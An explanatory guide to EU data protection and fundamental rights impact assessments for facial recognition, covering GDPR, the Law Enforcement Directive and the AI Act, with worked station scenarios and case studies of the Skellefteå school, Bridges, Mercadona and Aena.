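Suppose the team finishes with these results. The national law sets out the permitted purposes, who may go on a watchlist and the rules on deletion. Finding missing people and suspects in serious offences is a genuine objective. Moreau, the lawyer, thinks mass scanning damages the essence of data protection, but Keller, the analyst, thinks immediate deletion and prior court authorisation prevent this. The team records both views in its report and continues.

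The plan fails the necessity test. The force can link only 6 of the 450 suspects to the station in the past six months, and officers have not visited the last known address of 310 of the suspects. Of the 50 missing people, 38 are adults who left home with no sign that they are in danger, and nothing connects the other 12 with this station. The force chose the site because it is busy, but that increases the number of people scanned without making any particular person more likely to pass.

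The team therefore advises against the twelve-week operation, and the police chief accepts the advice. Better software would not have changed the result, because the police lack evidence that the people on the list will be there. The police should first visit the 310 addresses.

Three weeks later, detectives learn that a man wanted for murder plans to meet a relative arriving by train on one of three evenings. He has abandoned his home and his phone. Officers with his photograph watched the platforms the week before and missed him in the crowd. The detectives propose to use face recognition at two entrances from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m. on those evenings, with only his face on the watchlist.

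The system would scan about 45,000 people, roughly 0.5% of the original number. With one image on the list and a threshold of 45, the published error rates suggest almost no chance of a false alert. The entrance beside the night shelter stays free of cameras, and no demonstration is scheduled. The team updates its assessment and advises the force to seek authorisation from the court. Moreau dissents because the system would still scan 45,000 people who are not suspected of anything, and the published report includes the dissent.

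The force must stop or reconsider if any of these facts changes:

- detectives find the man's address, or can arrest him at the relative's home;
- the source turns out to be unreliable, or the relative changes travel plans;
- people call a demonstration in the square for one of the evenings;
- officers fail the test alerts, or the engineer finds templates that the system should have deleted;
- someone asks to add more names without separate evidence for each.

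The search for a missing child could justify a similar operation if, for example, a friend reported that the child planned to catch a train that evening. So could the search for any of the six suspects linked to the station, if new information pointed to a particular time and other methods had failed. The court can still refuse authorisation in any of these cases.

### The dispute over a ban

Moreau's objection would apply to any live operation, however short. In 2021 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions, called for a "general ban" on such uses, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition in Europe*. The EDPB repeated the call in its guidelines. In a passage quoted by the digital rights organisation Access Now, it argues that remote biometric identification in public "does not have a place in a democratic society". The call also covers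 systems that sort people by traits such as ethnicity, systems that infer emotions, and police use of face databases built through mass collection.

Civil society campaigns go further in some respects. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *Remote biometric identification* (2023), written for its Reclaim Your Face campaign, that these systems eliminate anonymity and interfere with people's enjoyment of public spaces. In its response to the EDPB's draft guidelines, EDRi welcomed them but criticised member states such as France and Italy for using biometric systems in breach of the Law Enforcement Directive. In *European Court of Human Rights*, ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation that intervened in the Glukhin case, calls for a moratorium on all biometric technologies, including those that companies use.

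The case for regulated police use starts from the victims of serious crime, and even the EDPB accepts part of it. When presenting the draft guidelines, its chair at the time, Andrea Jelinek, named the "swift identification of suspects of serious crimes" as a benefit (*EDPD adopts guidelines on the use of facial recognition technology*, 2022). In Glukhin, the judges considered it beyond dispute that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. The Bulgarian government defended its police records before the CJEU by arguing that biometric data help to link offences, including across borders.

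Supporters of regulating live face recognition rather than banning it argue that officers have always looked for wanted faces in crowds, and that software does this faster and sometimes more accurately. They object that a ban would apply even when police know that a kidnapper is about to board a train. They would rather have a court decide each case, and the AI Act largely follows this approach.

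An assessment can establish many of the facts in this dispute, such as whether police tried other methods, how many people a camera would scan, how often officers catch false matches and whether the system deletes templates. Some plans will fail on these facts alone, as the first station plan did. Neither a failed plan nor one successful arrest is enough to show whether a ban is right.

An impact assessment cannot determine how much anonymity people should have in public, or whether a future government would misuse cameras that the present one installed for good reasons. It also covers only one operation at a time. Short, well-justified searches at two hundred stations could each pass, and a commuter might still walk past a live camera every week. No single police force can limit this combined exposure, so the decision belongs to parliament. Each force can help by publishing how many live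 operations it ran in a year, how many people it scanned and how many it found.

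## Joining the assessment to data protection compliance

The police force at the station needs both a DPIA and a FRIA for the same cameras. If two offices write them, both will interview the same officers and the results may conflict. For example, one office might commit in the DPIA to deleting records of alerts after three months, while the other writes a FRIA that depends on keeping them for six. A single team can avoid this by collecting the facts once and using them for both documents.

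### What each document must contain

The table compares Article 35(7) of the GDPR and Article 27 of the Law Enforcement Directive with Article 27(1) of the AI Act. The fourth column shows what an assessor would add to follow FRA's non-binding advice.

| Item | DPIA | FRIA | FRA's advice adds | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | GDPR: a systematic description of the processing and its purposes. Directive: a general description | The deployer's processes that will use the system, in line with its intended purpose | Who is on the watchlist and where the cameras stand | Strong |
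| Time | Not listed | How long and how often the deployer will use the system | Regular reassessment during use | FRIA only |
| Necessity and proportionality | GDPR: listed. Directive: not listed here, but its rule on biometric data demands strict necessity | Not listed | A stricter test for identification than for verification | DPIA only |
| People affected | Data subjects, the people whose data the controller processes | All categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect | Particular attention to children, older people and people with disabilities | Partial. A DPIA usually leaves out people who stay away because of the cameras |
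| Risks | Risks to data subjects' rights and freedoms | Specific risks of harm to each group, taking account of the provider's information | Dignity, non-discrimination, expression, assembly, good administration, an effective remedy and a fair trial, besides privacy and data protection | Partial. A DPIA usually covers privacy and data protection but little else |
| Human oversight | Not listed, though it may be one of the safeguards | How the deployer will carry out oversight under the instructions for use | Dignified treatment of people whom officers stop | Partial. A DPIA usually leaves out conduct during stops |
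| Safeguards | Measures against the risks, including security, and ways to demonstrate compliance | What the deployer will do if harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | Access to a court and independent supervision | Partial. A DPIA usually leaves out complaints about stops |

The entries on what a DPIA "usually" leaves out are based on FRA's interviews, which did not use a representative sample. An assessor should therefore read a particular DPIA before assuming that it has these gaps.

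A deployer could cover all six points that Article 27(1) requires in a FRIA without asking whether it needs face recognition at all, because necessity is not among them. This is a serious gap, and the DPIA has to supply the missing analysis. For live police use, the court's authorisation also requires it.

Many DPIAs have a narrow focus, more from habit than because the law requires it. Both data protection laws refer to risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which include more than privacy. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, gave freedom of speech, freedom of movement and the prohibition of discrimination as examples in its 2017 guidelines on DPIAs. A DPIA for street cameras that leaves out the effects on protesters may therefore be incomplete under data protection law, even if the controller doesn't need a FRIA.

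The FRIA still covers more people than the data protection assessment, because it includes everyone the system is likely to affect. Someone who stays at home because of the cameras is not a data subject, since the system never processes their face. The GDPR and the Directive require controllers to consider "other persons concerned" when they choose safeguards, but a team that lists only data subjects can easily miss this person.

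### One file, two conclusions

The common file can hold the description of the deployment, the legal and necessity analysis, the test results, the ratings for each right and the list of safeguards. The DPIA and the FRIA draw on all of this but need separate conclusions. The DPIA must establish whether a high risk remains, because the controller may have to consult the data protection authority if it does. The FRIA must set out what the deployer will do if someone suffers harm.

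An index at the front should give the page for each item that the law requires. Inspectors can then find the complaints procedure quickly, and the team can spot gaps. For example, if the only entry for "groups likely to be affected" points to a sentence about "members of the public", the team still needs to identify the specific groups.

Organisations that share a file keep their separate responsibilities. If the railway company owns the station cameras and passes the video to the police, it may need its own DPIA under the GDPR for doing so. The company and the police can share the site plan and passenger figures, but each has to reach its own conclusion about its own processing.

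### What Article 27(4) now allows

Article 27(4) of the AI Act applies when a DPIA already meets one of the FRIA obligations. The original 2024 text said that the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA, which left it unclear whether the deployer could write a short supplement or had to produce a full second document that repeated much of the first.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph. The deployer may now cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA, or copy the relevant parts into it. The Official Journal published this wording on 24 July 2026. Some online copies of the Act still show the 2024 version, so an assessor should check which one a template or a law firm's note uses.

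The new wording reduces repetition but doesn't remove the duty to carry out a FRIA. A deployer can refer to the DPIA only for obligations that the DPIA already meets. At the station, the DPIA's description of the cameras and watchlist would probably cover much of the first point in Article 27(1). A line reading "risk to data subjects: medium" would not cover the specific risks to demonstrators or shelter residents.

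The AI Act does not let a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) replace a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The Omnibus restates that the Act leaves the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive unaffected, apart from two listed provisions on special uses of data. A police force that writes the FRIA first can reuse its text in the DPIA, but the DPIA must still contain everything data protection law requires.

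Cross-references can cause trouble when the DPIA is confidential or changes later. If the FRIA refers to "section 4 of the DPIA" and the market surveillance authority has no copy, the authority can't check the answer. If the force then rewrites section 4, the FRIA changes without anyone approving it. The team should attach the sections it relies on, with the version date, though short passages are simpler to copy into the FRIA.

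### Templates and proposed changes to the GDPR

The Omnibus also requires the AI Office's questionnaire for FRIAs to allow cross-references, where relevant. Article 27(5) sets no deadline for the questionnaire, but a recital of the Omnibus calls for the Commission to have measures that support compliance with the high-risk rules ready "in due time". The AI Office was still developing the questionnaire in the summer of 2026, according to *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a web page by the software vendor Aona AI.

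Until an official form is available, a team can use the six points of Article 27(1) as headings and move its answers into the form later. The Catalan and ECNL templates can help with the analysis, but neither is official.

In 2025 the EDPB announced that it would produce templates for organisations. A common format would make DPIAs easier to compare. The EDPB also began work that year with the Commission on joint guidelines about the AI Act and data protection law. An assessor should look for the latest versions of the templates and guidelines before choosing a format.

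Changes to the GDPR itself are in a separate proposal. The Commission published two omnibus proposals on 19 November 2025, one on AI and the other on data and cybersecurity rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The AI proposal became law in July 2026. The Council of the EU (2026) reported in June that its presidency had presented five compromise texts on the other proposal since January.

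The European Commission's proposal on data rules would replace the national lists of operations that do or don't need a DPIA with EU-wide lists, and introduce a common template and method for DPIAs. It would also add an exception to the ban on processing biometric data, which would let a controller verify someone's identity if the biometric data, or the means needed for the check, were under that person's sole control. This might cover a phone that compares a face with a face template stored only on the phone. A supermarket's watchlist wouldn't qualify, because it identifies people and the supermarket controls the face templates.

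The member states' ambassadors discussed the proposal on 8 June and gave guidance mainly on trade secrets, cookie consent and the reporting of security incidents. This does not mean that governments had agreed on DPIAs or biometric data. The Commission's proposal does not amend the Law Enforcement Directive, so it would not change the DPIA that police need to search for suspects. Other controllers have to follow the current GDPR unless an amendment has taken effect.

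### Who does the work

The controller is responsible for the DPIA and the deployer for the FRIA. At the station the police force is both, so its chief can't pass responsibility to the data protection officer or the supplier, though the team can divide the work.

| Role | Work | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Project lead | Writes the description, collects evidence from officers and keeps the file current | Does not approve the project |
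| Data protection officer | Advises on the DPIA, monitors how the force carries it out and deals with the data protection authority | Does not decide whether to deploy |
| Legal staff | Check the legal basis and the AI Act classification, and prepare the request to the court | Rely on others for facts about the site |
| Equality staff | Choose the groups for testing, help plan the consultation and examine stops by group | Need access to the stop records |
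| Supplier | Provides test reports, logs and information about known limits | Does not rate the effects on rights |
| Senior approver | Accepts or rejects the remaining risks and can stop the system | Cannot approve an unlawful plan |

Under the GDPR, a controller that has a data protection officer must seek the officer's advice on the DPIA. Under the Directive, the officer advises "where requested", so a police force should make the request in writing and early enough for the advice to matter. If the officer writes the whole DPIA, nobody independent is left to check it. The GDPR also forbids controllers to give the officer tasks that create a conflict of interest, such as deciding the system's purposes.

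The file should contain the officer's advice in the officer's own words. If the chief rejects it, the reasons should appear beside it and be specific enough for the team to check whether they are true. For example, the chief could write "We rejected the advice to close the north entrance because passengers in wheelchairs have no other way in", rather than just "Noted".

The senior approver needs enough knowledge of the system to question it and enough time to review each project properly. The UK's data protection regulator has called for clear senior oversight of police staff who use face recognition, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The regulator audited a sample of forces in England and Wales and found mixed compliance. It has no authority over EU police forces, but they can adopt the same kind of oversight.

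### How police and data protection authorities cope in practice

This division of work assumes that data protection officers have time for it and that someone outside the force checks the result. FRA's *The Law Enforcement Directive* (2026) examines practice in all member states and identifies problems with how authorities understand and comply with the rules, with the role and resources of data protection officers, and with supervision. According to an EDPB (2026) questionnaire for national authorities, the research is based on interviews with police and similar authorities, prosecutors and data protection authorities. FRA's report covers the Directive in general, so it doesn't measure how police assess face recognition.

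EDRi's *Research study* (2026) covers five member states and calls the implementation of the Directive "fragmented and insufficient" eight years after it began to apply. EDRi campaigns for stronger data protection and commissioned the study, so the study's conclusion is less independent than FRA's. But the two organisations used different samples, and both found problems with implementation. In January, the EDPB (2026) adopted a report on the Directive that draws on the views of national data protection authorities about the period from January 2022 to August 2025.

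A police force can plan around its national authority's limited resources, even though it can't increase them. Before setting a launch date, it should ask the data protection officer how many working days the review will take and who will cover absences. It should also ask the authority how long a consultation is likely to take and what information it will want. A data protection officer with two free days cannot properly review a file of several hundred pages, and their signature would be little evidence of the assessment's quality.

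### When to consult the data protection authority

Prior consultation means that a controller asks the data protection authority for advice before processing begins. FRA (2019) treats it as part of every DPIA for face recognition. The legal duty is narrower and differs between the two laws.

| | GDPR, Article 36 | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | The DPIA shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce by reasonable means | The same |
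| Second trigger | None, but national law may require consultation for tasks in the public interest | The type of processing itself involves a high risk, particularly when it uses new technology |
| Scope | Any processing under the GDPR | Processing that will form part of a new filing system |
| Who consults | The controller | The controller or the processor, under national law |
| Time for written advice | Up to eight weeks, plus six in complex cases | Up to six weeks, plus one month in complex cases |

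Both articles describe the main trigger as processing that would result in a high risk "in the absence of measures" by the controller. Read literally, this wording would cover every DPIA that finds a high risk before safeguards, which is close to FRA's view. Recitals 84 and 94 of the GDPR point to a narrower reading, because they refer to risks that the controller can't mitigate with available technology at a reasonable cost. Data protection authorities generally follow the narrower reading.

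Suppose a supermarket finds a high risk that guards will wrongly accuse customers. It introduces a second check, tests it and shows that wrongful accusations have become very unlikely. If no other high risk remains, the supermarket doesn't have to consult the authority, unless national law adds a duty. If the risk is still high, the supermarket must consult the authority or give up the plan.

This rule gives controllers a reason to call the remaining risk "medium". An assessor should therefore ask for evidence behind every reduction from "high". At the station, Moreau still rated the effect on assembly as "high" after the force agreed to switch off and cover the cameras during demonstrations. The force would find it hard to explain why a risk that its own assessor rated "high" is not high in the legal sense, even though the team's scale is not a legal definition.

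For police, the second trigger often leads to the result FRA describes, since it applies even if the force believes its safeguards are adequate. In its guidelines for police, the EDPB considers most uses of face recognition inherently high-risk and says the force should consult the authority before deployment. National authorities may also publish lists of police operations that always need consultation.

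The term "new filing system" is open to some interpretation. A filing system is a structured set of personal data searchable by specific criteria. A new watchlist clearly fits the definition. A force that replaces the software for its existing database of custody photographs might argue that it has not created a new filing system. But new software often needs new templates, and a searchable collection of those could itself be a new filing system, so a force in doubt should consult the supervisory authority.

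The authority's advice does not replace the court's authorisation. Its failure to reply in time does not count as approval either, because under recital 94 of the GDPR it can still intervene later and even prohibit the processing. Consultation also cannot make up for a missing legal basis, so the authority cannot permit the supermarket to process biometric data if no exception allows it.

Timing is a particular problem for urgent police operations. Detectives who learn on Monday that a murder suspect will meet a relative on Thursday can't wait six weeks for advice. The station force therefore needs to consult the authority in advance about the system, describing the software, the largest permitted watchlist, the deletion rules and the kinds of operation it expects. The force can then prepare a short update and a request to the court for each operation. An operation outside those limits may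 need a new consultation.

### Records, contracts and requests

Under both data protection laws, controllers must keep a record of their processing activities, including the purposes, the categories of people and data, the recipients and, where possible, the time limits for deletion. Under the Directive, the record must also state the legal basis. The team should take these entries from the assessment and give them the same version date. If the record lists "crime prevention" as a purpose but the DPIA permits only searches for named murder suspects, an officer could comply with the record and still breach the DPIA.

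Police must also log who consults or discloses data in their automated systems, when and why. Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing* reports that the EDPB's guidelines treat documenting operations within the system as especially important. Without such logs, the force could not show a court that a search stayed within its authorisation.

The AI Act affects how long the force must keep some of this information. Once the high-risk duties apply, the system's logs will have to include the images that led to a match and identify the people who checked the result. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless EU or national law provides otherwise. The station's plan to delete alert records after three months could be too short from December 2027. The team should settle this conflict in the shared file and restrict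 access to the logs during the extra months.

Bias tests need their own entry if they use data on ethnic origin or other special categories. The Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act, which exceptionally allows deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias. The processing records must explain why using this data was strictly necessary and why other data, such as synthetic images, would not have been enough. Article 4a also forbids access by "other parties". A force that wants an outside laboratory to run the test should first establish whether that condition rules this out, or whether it can rely on a different legal basis.

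A supplier that only sells software may never handle personal data. But if a supplier's engineers can see passengers' faces when they connect remotely, the supplier is probably a processor, an organisation that handles data on the controller's behalf. The GDPR then requires a contract under which the supplier helps with the DPIA and with prior consultation. The Directive's list of contract terms includes neither, so a police force should add both. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, deployers carrying out a DPIA must also use the information that the Act requires providers to supply.

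Privacy notices should also match the assessment. If the DPIA relies on signs to reduce secrecy, the signs must be in place before the cameras start. Under Recital 93 of the AI Act, deployers should tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them, including the system's purpose and the type of decision. For law enforcement, the Directive's rules on information apply, which let national law delay or restrict some details. Police can put up a sign announcing their use of face recognition without naming the suspect.

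Requests for access are harder to answer. Suppose a commuter asks whether the station cameras scanned her face on Tuesday. If the system deleted her facial template immediately, the police have nothing to search, and they shouldn't make a new template from her photograph just to confirm that. They can explain when the cameras ran, what data the system deleted and how she can complain. If officers stopped her after an alert, they should be able to find the record using her name or the time of the stop.

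A request from someone who may be on the watchlist needs a different answer. The Council of the EU notes that member states may restrict the rights of access, correction and deletion under the Directive. If a restriction applies, the force may give the same neutral reply to everyone who asks, whether or not they are on the list, so that it doesn't reveal who is wanted. The person can ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf. EDRi's *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (2026) discusses errors, opacity and obstacles to using these rights in police work.

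### Notification and publication

The deployer must include the completed questionnaire when it reports the results of a FRIA to the market surveillance authority. If the AI Office has not yet published the questionnaire, the deployer can submit its answers under the headings in Article 27(1) and ask the authority whether it wants another format.

For police face recognition, the AI Act requires member states to choose as market surveillance authority either the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. A police force may therefore deal with the same office for both the DPIA and the FRIA, but it should still make two submissions. Notifying the authority of the results of a finished FRIA does not count as prior consultation on the DPIA, because the purpose of prior consultation is to get advice before processing begins.

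Neither the GDPR nor the Directive requires controllers to publish a DPIA. The EDPB, like FRA, favours publication and recommends that police release at least the main findings. The AI Act's public database will contain summaries of the FRIA and the DPIA for many public bodies, but police entries for face recognition go into the closed section and do not have to include those summaries. If a police force doesn't publish its assessment voluntarily, the public may learn about it only through a request under national transparency law.

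A force can make publication easier by writing the public version alongside the full one and putting sensitive details in annexes. For the three-evening operation, it could publish the general assessment of the system in advance, including the system's permitted purposes, error rates, deletion rules and complaints procedure. It could release the place, the dates and the number of people scanned after the operation, once this no longer endangers the investigation.

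Each redaction should have a stated reason and, where possible, an end date, such as "withheld until the arrest or for six months, whichever comes first". Someone who did not run the project should decide on the redactions, because the project lead may be tempted to hide a poor test result as "operationally sensitive". A supplier may ask the force to withhold details of its algorithm, but that request would not normally justify hiding how often the system was wrong at the station.

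### When to reopen the assessment

The GDPR requires a review where necessary, at least when the risk changes. Under the AI Act, the deployer must update the FRIA when any of the listed information changes or is out of date, even if the risk stays the same. If the police extend the cameras' hours from four a day to six, for instance, they must update the FRIA because it describes how often they use the system.

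The Directive's article on DPIAs has no express rule on reviews, but police still have to be able to show that their processing is lawful. CSIC's *ALIGNER Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (AFRIA)* calls on police to review and update the assessment throughout the system's life, when the way the technology works or the circumstances of its use change. A force can turn this into a list of events that always trigger a review.

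| Event | What the team checks again | Step before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| New algorithm or version | Errors overall and by group, and the information from the supplier | Repeat the test on site |
| New threshold | False alerts, misses and the workload of officers who review alerts | Recalculate the expected numbers and test the new setting |
| New site or camera position | Who passes, nearby demonstrations, signs and the need for this place | Visit the site and consult people there |
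| New watchlist category | Legal basis, reasons for each entry and instructions for officers | For live use, obtain authorisation that covers the new category |
| New purpose | The whole assessment, starting with the law that applies | Treat it as a new project and check whether to consult the authority |
| New link to another database | Who gains access, how long data remain and whether the watchlist grows | Keep the link closed until the approver has signed |

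Changes to software settings deserve as much attention as new equipment. An operator could lower the threshold in seconds, so the system should require a second person's approval and record the old and new values.

The team should also reopen the file after a wrongful stop, a data leak, a failed round of test alerts or a relevant court judgment. It doesn't have to rewrite everything. After a single wrongful stop, it might examine the images, the officers' decisions and similar alerts from the previous month. If it finds that officers approved the match in two seconds, it needs to change the estimate of wrongful stops in both the DPIA and the FRIA.

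Some events call for a pause, such as a supplier installing an update without telling the force. The existing test results then no longer apply to the system in use, so the force should switch off the cameras until it has tested the new version. The senior approver should decide in writing whether to restart. The force should also keep earlier versions of the assessment on file so that a court or a passenger with a complaint can see which rules applied at the time.

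## How assessments have failed before regulators and courts

Data protection authorities and courts have examined the assessments behind several face recognition systems. The best-documented cases concern a Swedish school, a Welsh police force, a Spanish supermarket chain and Spain's airport operator. All four had written some form of assessment, but none persuaded the authority or the final court that it was good enough. The airport operator has said it will appeal.

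### Attendance checks at a Swedish school

A high school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, used a camera for three weeks to register 22 pupils as they entered a classroom. The school board estimated that registering pupils manually took ten minutes per lesson and that face recognition would save 17,280 hours a year. *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), the decision by Datainspektionen, the data protection authority, quotes the board's reasoning at length.

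The board kept the data on an offline computer in a locked cupboard, asked guardians for explicit consent and let pupils opt out. When the authority asked for a DPIA, the board pointed to an earlier risk assessment. There, it had acknowledged that the faces were sensitive biometric data, listed these precautions and concluded that it needed no special risk assessment. It thought it only had to approve the processing in its register and enter a reason.

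The authority found that the board had listed security measures without first assessing the risks to pupils' rights, and had not addressed proportionality. It considered the intrusion serious even though the trial was short and involved few pupils, because the camera filmed children in their everyday surroundings and they depended on the school. Given that dependence, it did not accept their consent as freely given. It also refused to treat pilots differently, since the GDPR contains no exemption for them.

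The board had breached Articles 5 (basic principles), 9 (special category data), 35 (DPIA) and 36 (prior consultation) of the GDPR. The authority, now called IMY, fined it 200,000 kronor, or about €20,000 according to IMY's summary, *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine*. It also warned the board that continuing would probably break the law again.

A sound assessment would have compared the camera with a roll call or an attendance card. The board's own papers listed the risk that a headscarf could cause identification to fail as a technical drawback. The assessment should also have considered that the system could repeatedly mark a Muslim pupil absent as a result. No exception allowed the school to process the biometric data, so a sound assessment would have concluded that the project should not start.

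### Bridges v South Wales Police

South Wales Police used live face recognition on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged two of these deployments and the force's continuing use of the system. He lost at first, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

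In one deployment, police used face recognition on a Cardiff shopping street four days before Christmas. They had three watchlists: one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and officers made two arrests.

In its DPIA, the force recognised that people might find the technology intrusive and explained why it considered the interference with privacy lawful. The judges therefore rejected some of the criticism of the document. But they found that the force's rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The DPIA did not limit where the force could use the system in future. It recorded only that the force had tried it at "all event types", from concerts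 to indoor arenas.

Because of this discretion, the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The DPIA assumed that it was. It therefore failed to assess the risks that the discretion created or to provide safeguards against them, and the judges held that it breached the UK's Data Protection Act. A sound DPIA would have set criteria for each watchlist category and required reasonable grounds to expect the people on the list to be at the chosen place.

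Bridges argued that the DPIA ignored freedom of expression and assembly, and the Information Commissioner argued that it ignored racial and gender bias. The judges did not decide either point because they held that both fell outside this ground of appeal. An assessor therefore can't cite the judgment as authority that a DPIA must cover the right to protest.

A separate British rule, the public sector equality duty, requires authorities to give proper thought to eliminating discrimination. The force made one initial equality assessment in April 2017 and never followed it up. During the litigation, it relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 false. White northern Europeans made up 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones, and the officer saw no sign of bias.

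The Court of Appeal rejected this evidence because nobody knew who had passed the cameras without an alert. Without that information, the list of alerts cannot show whether the false alert rate was higher for one group than another. Suppose 100,000 people passed and three of the 208 false alerts concerned people who were not white. If 5,000 of the passers-by were not white, their false alert rate was 0.06%, well below the 0.22% for white people. If only 500 were not white, their rate was 0.6%, about three times as high as for white people.

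The force could not use its records to check the software for bias because it deleted the data of people who triggered no alert, which was itself a safeguard. The judges accepted this but said that the software might still be biased and that the force had to test it. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but held that it did not relieve the police of their own duty. An officer's review of each match did not relieve them of it either, since people also misidentify faces. Testing the software on volunteers whose sex and ethnic origin were known would have avoided the problem of the deleted data.

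The judges did not find that the software was biased. They imposed no fine and did not order the force to stop, because both sides agreed that a formal declaration of the breaches was enough.

The lower court had accepted the same DPIA eleven months earlier. *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, describes the force's data protection documents as having "just about passed muster". The lower court asked only whether the force had started from a demonstrably false premise or done a clearly inadequate job. This ruling is the closest any of the four organisations came to having its assessment approved. Approvals are generally hard to find because authorities publish decisions when they issue fines, but usually have no reason to publish anything when they are satisfied with a DPIA.

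### Mercadona's shops

The supermarket chain Mercadona used face recognition in 48 Spanish shops for several months to detect people with criminal convictions or restraining orders connected with its stores. The cameras also captured every other customer, including children, and the chain's employees, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Spanish DPA fines supermarket chain 2,520,000 EUR for unlawful use*.

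Mercadona took the steps in the wrong order. *Límites y garantías constitucionales frente a la identificación biométrica* (Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer, 2022) explains that the company asked a criminal court to authorise face recognition before it had done a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and launched the pilot without consulting the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD. The criminal court refused, and a higher court in Barcelona rejected Mercadona's appeal. The company still maintained that it was acting in the public interest by helping to enforce court orders.

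The AEPD found Mercadona's DPIA incomplete because it ignored the risks to employees. It also found that Mercadona had no valid legal basis, had not informed people adequately and had collected too much data. In July 2021, it set a fine of €3.15 million, reduced to €2.52 million, for all these breaches and not just the incomplete DPIA.

A sound DPIA would have analysed the people Mercadona was looking for, other customers and staff separately. Staff needed their own analysis because they had to pass the cameras on every shift, whereas customers could shop elsewhere. Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer add that Mercadona never considered which legal basis would cover customers who did not match anyone. They also ask where a wrongly identified customer could have complained, since Mercadona ran the software but expected the police to act on a match. Mercadona should have specified in the DPIA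 who would correct such an error and how quickly.

### Aena's airports

Aena, which runs Spain's airports, received a much larger fine for an optional face recognition system. Passengers who registered their faces at a kiosk could use it to pass through security and boarding. Aena ran pilots from 2019 and introduced the system at eight airports in October 2023.

Spain's official gazette, the BOE (2026), lists a fine of €10,043,002 against Aena for a single breach of Article 35 of the GDPR. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Aena, S.M.E., S.A* dates the decision to 6 November 2025. According to the law firm CMS, it is the highest data protection fine in Spain so far, slightly above Google's €10 million fine. The Majorca Daily Bulletin (2025) reported that the AEPD also confirmed that Aena may not resume the processing until it has a compliant DPIA.

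Aena wrote several versions of its DPIA, but the AEPD concluded that none showed the system was necessary and proportionate. The AEPD had suggested contactless readers for national identity cards. Aena accepted that these would identify passengers just as well, but rejected them because they would not improve passenger flow as much. PPC Land's *Spain's AENA receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures* misstates the fine, but describes the DPIA versions in more detail than most press reports.

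Speed can be a legitimate aim, but Aena had to show how much time face recognition would save and why that justified using biometric data. A sound comparison could be short. Suppose a card reader takes five seconds per passenger and a camera takes three. For a flight with 180 passengers in one queue, the camera would save six minutes if everybody registered, 72 seconds if only one in five did, and nothing if the aircraft wasn't ready.

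PPC Land reports further defects in the assessment. Aena used the AEPD's risk tool as its only method, did not identify which risks still lacked adequate safeguards, and had no proper plan for reviewing the assessment.

Aena (2025) called the breach a formal one. It said it had completed its assessments before each programme began, that passengers had given informed consent and that no data had leaked. It considers the fine disproportionate and said it would challenge it in court. During the proceedings, it had also argued that the AEPD was applying standards that emerged only later. The AEPD replied that Aena had known from its first consultation that it had to demonstrate proportionality. According to The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025), Aena acknowledged the high risk in January 2020 and consulted the AEPD twice.

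A court may still reduce or annul the fine. For now, the decision shows that consent and good security do not make up for a missing necessity analysis, and that prior consultation does not protect a controller that fails to act on the authority's objections.

### What weight the rulings carry in the EU

The Swedish and Spanish decisions bind only the organisations they address, but they apply the GDPR, which governs controllers in every member state. A French supermarket can expect its data protection authority to read these decisions, although the authority may reach a different view. The decisions do not directly interpret the Law Enforcement Directive.

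Bridges is the only police case of the four, and it binds nobody in the EU. The court ruled after the UK had left, during the transition period. A European court could still find the ruling persuasive, because the data protection provisions in dispute implemented the Directive and the Convention applies in all member states. The part on bias is less persuasive because it depends on a British statute. An assessor in the EU should base the same requirement on Article 21 of the Charter, which prohibits discrimination, and on national equality law.

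One part of the judgment helps the police. The Court of Appeal considered the effect on Bridges negligible and held that a very small effect does not become weightier because it also reaches other people. But Bridges had complained about the use of the technology against himself on two occasions, whereas a DPIA has to consider everyone the system scans. The EDPB does not regard a scan without a match as negligible, and the ruling came three years before the Strasbourg judgment in Glukhin. The passage is therefore weak authority for a police force that wants to dismiss the effect on 100,000 passengers.

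### Signs of a weak assessment

The same defects recur in these cases, and a reader can often spot them in the document before knowing much about the technology.

| Failure | Example | Sign in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Rights beyond privacy ignored | Skellefteå treated headscarves as a technical issue | The risks are mostly leaks and hacking, and nobody is wrongly stopped, excluded or deterred |
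| Affected people left out | Mercadona overlooked its staff | The text describes the people the operator wants to find, but not the others it scans |
| Necessity asserted without evidence | Aena did not justify using biometric data | Words such as "efficient" or "secure" appear without figures, dates or sources |
| Alternatives not compared | Aena dismissed identity card readers | One sentence rejects each alternative, or the test is one that only face recognition can pass |
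| Bias untested | South Wales Police relied on a review of alerts | The evidence is a supplier's assurance, or a breakdown of alerts without the number of people scanned in each group |
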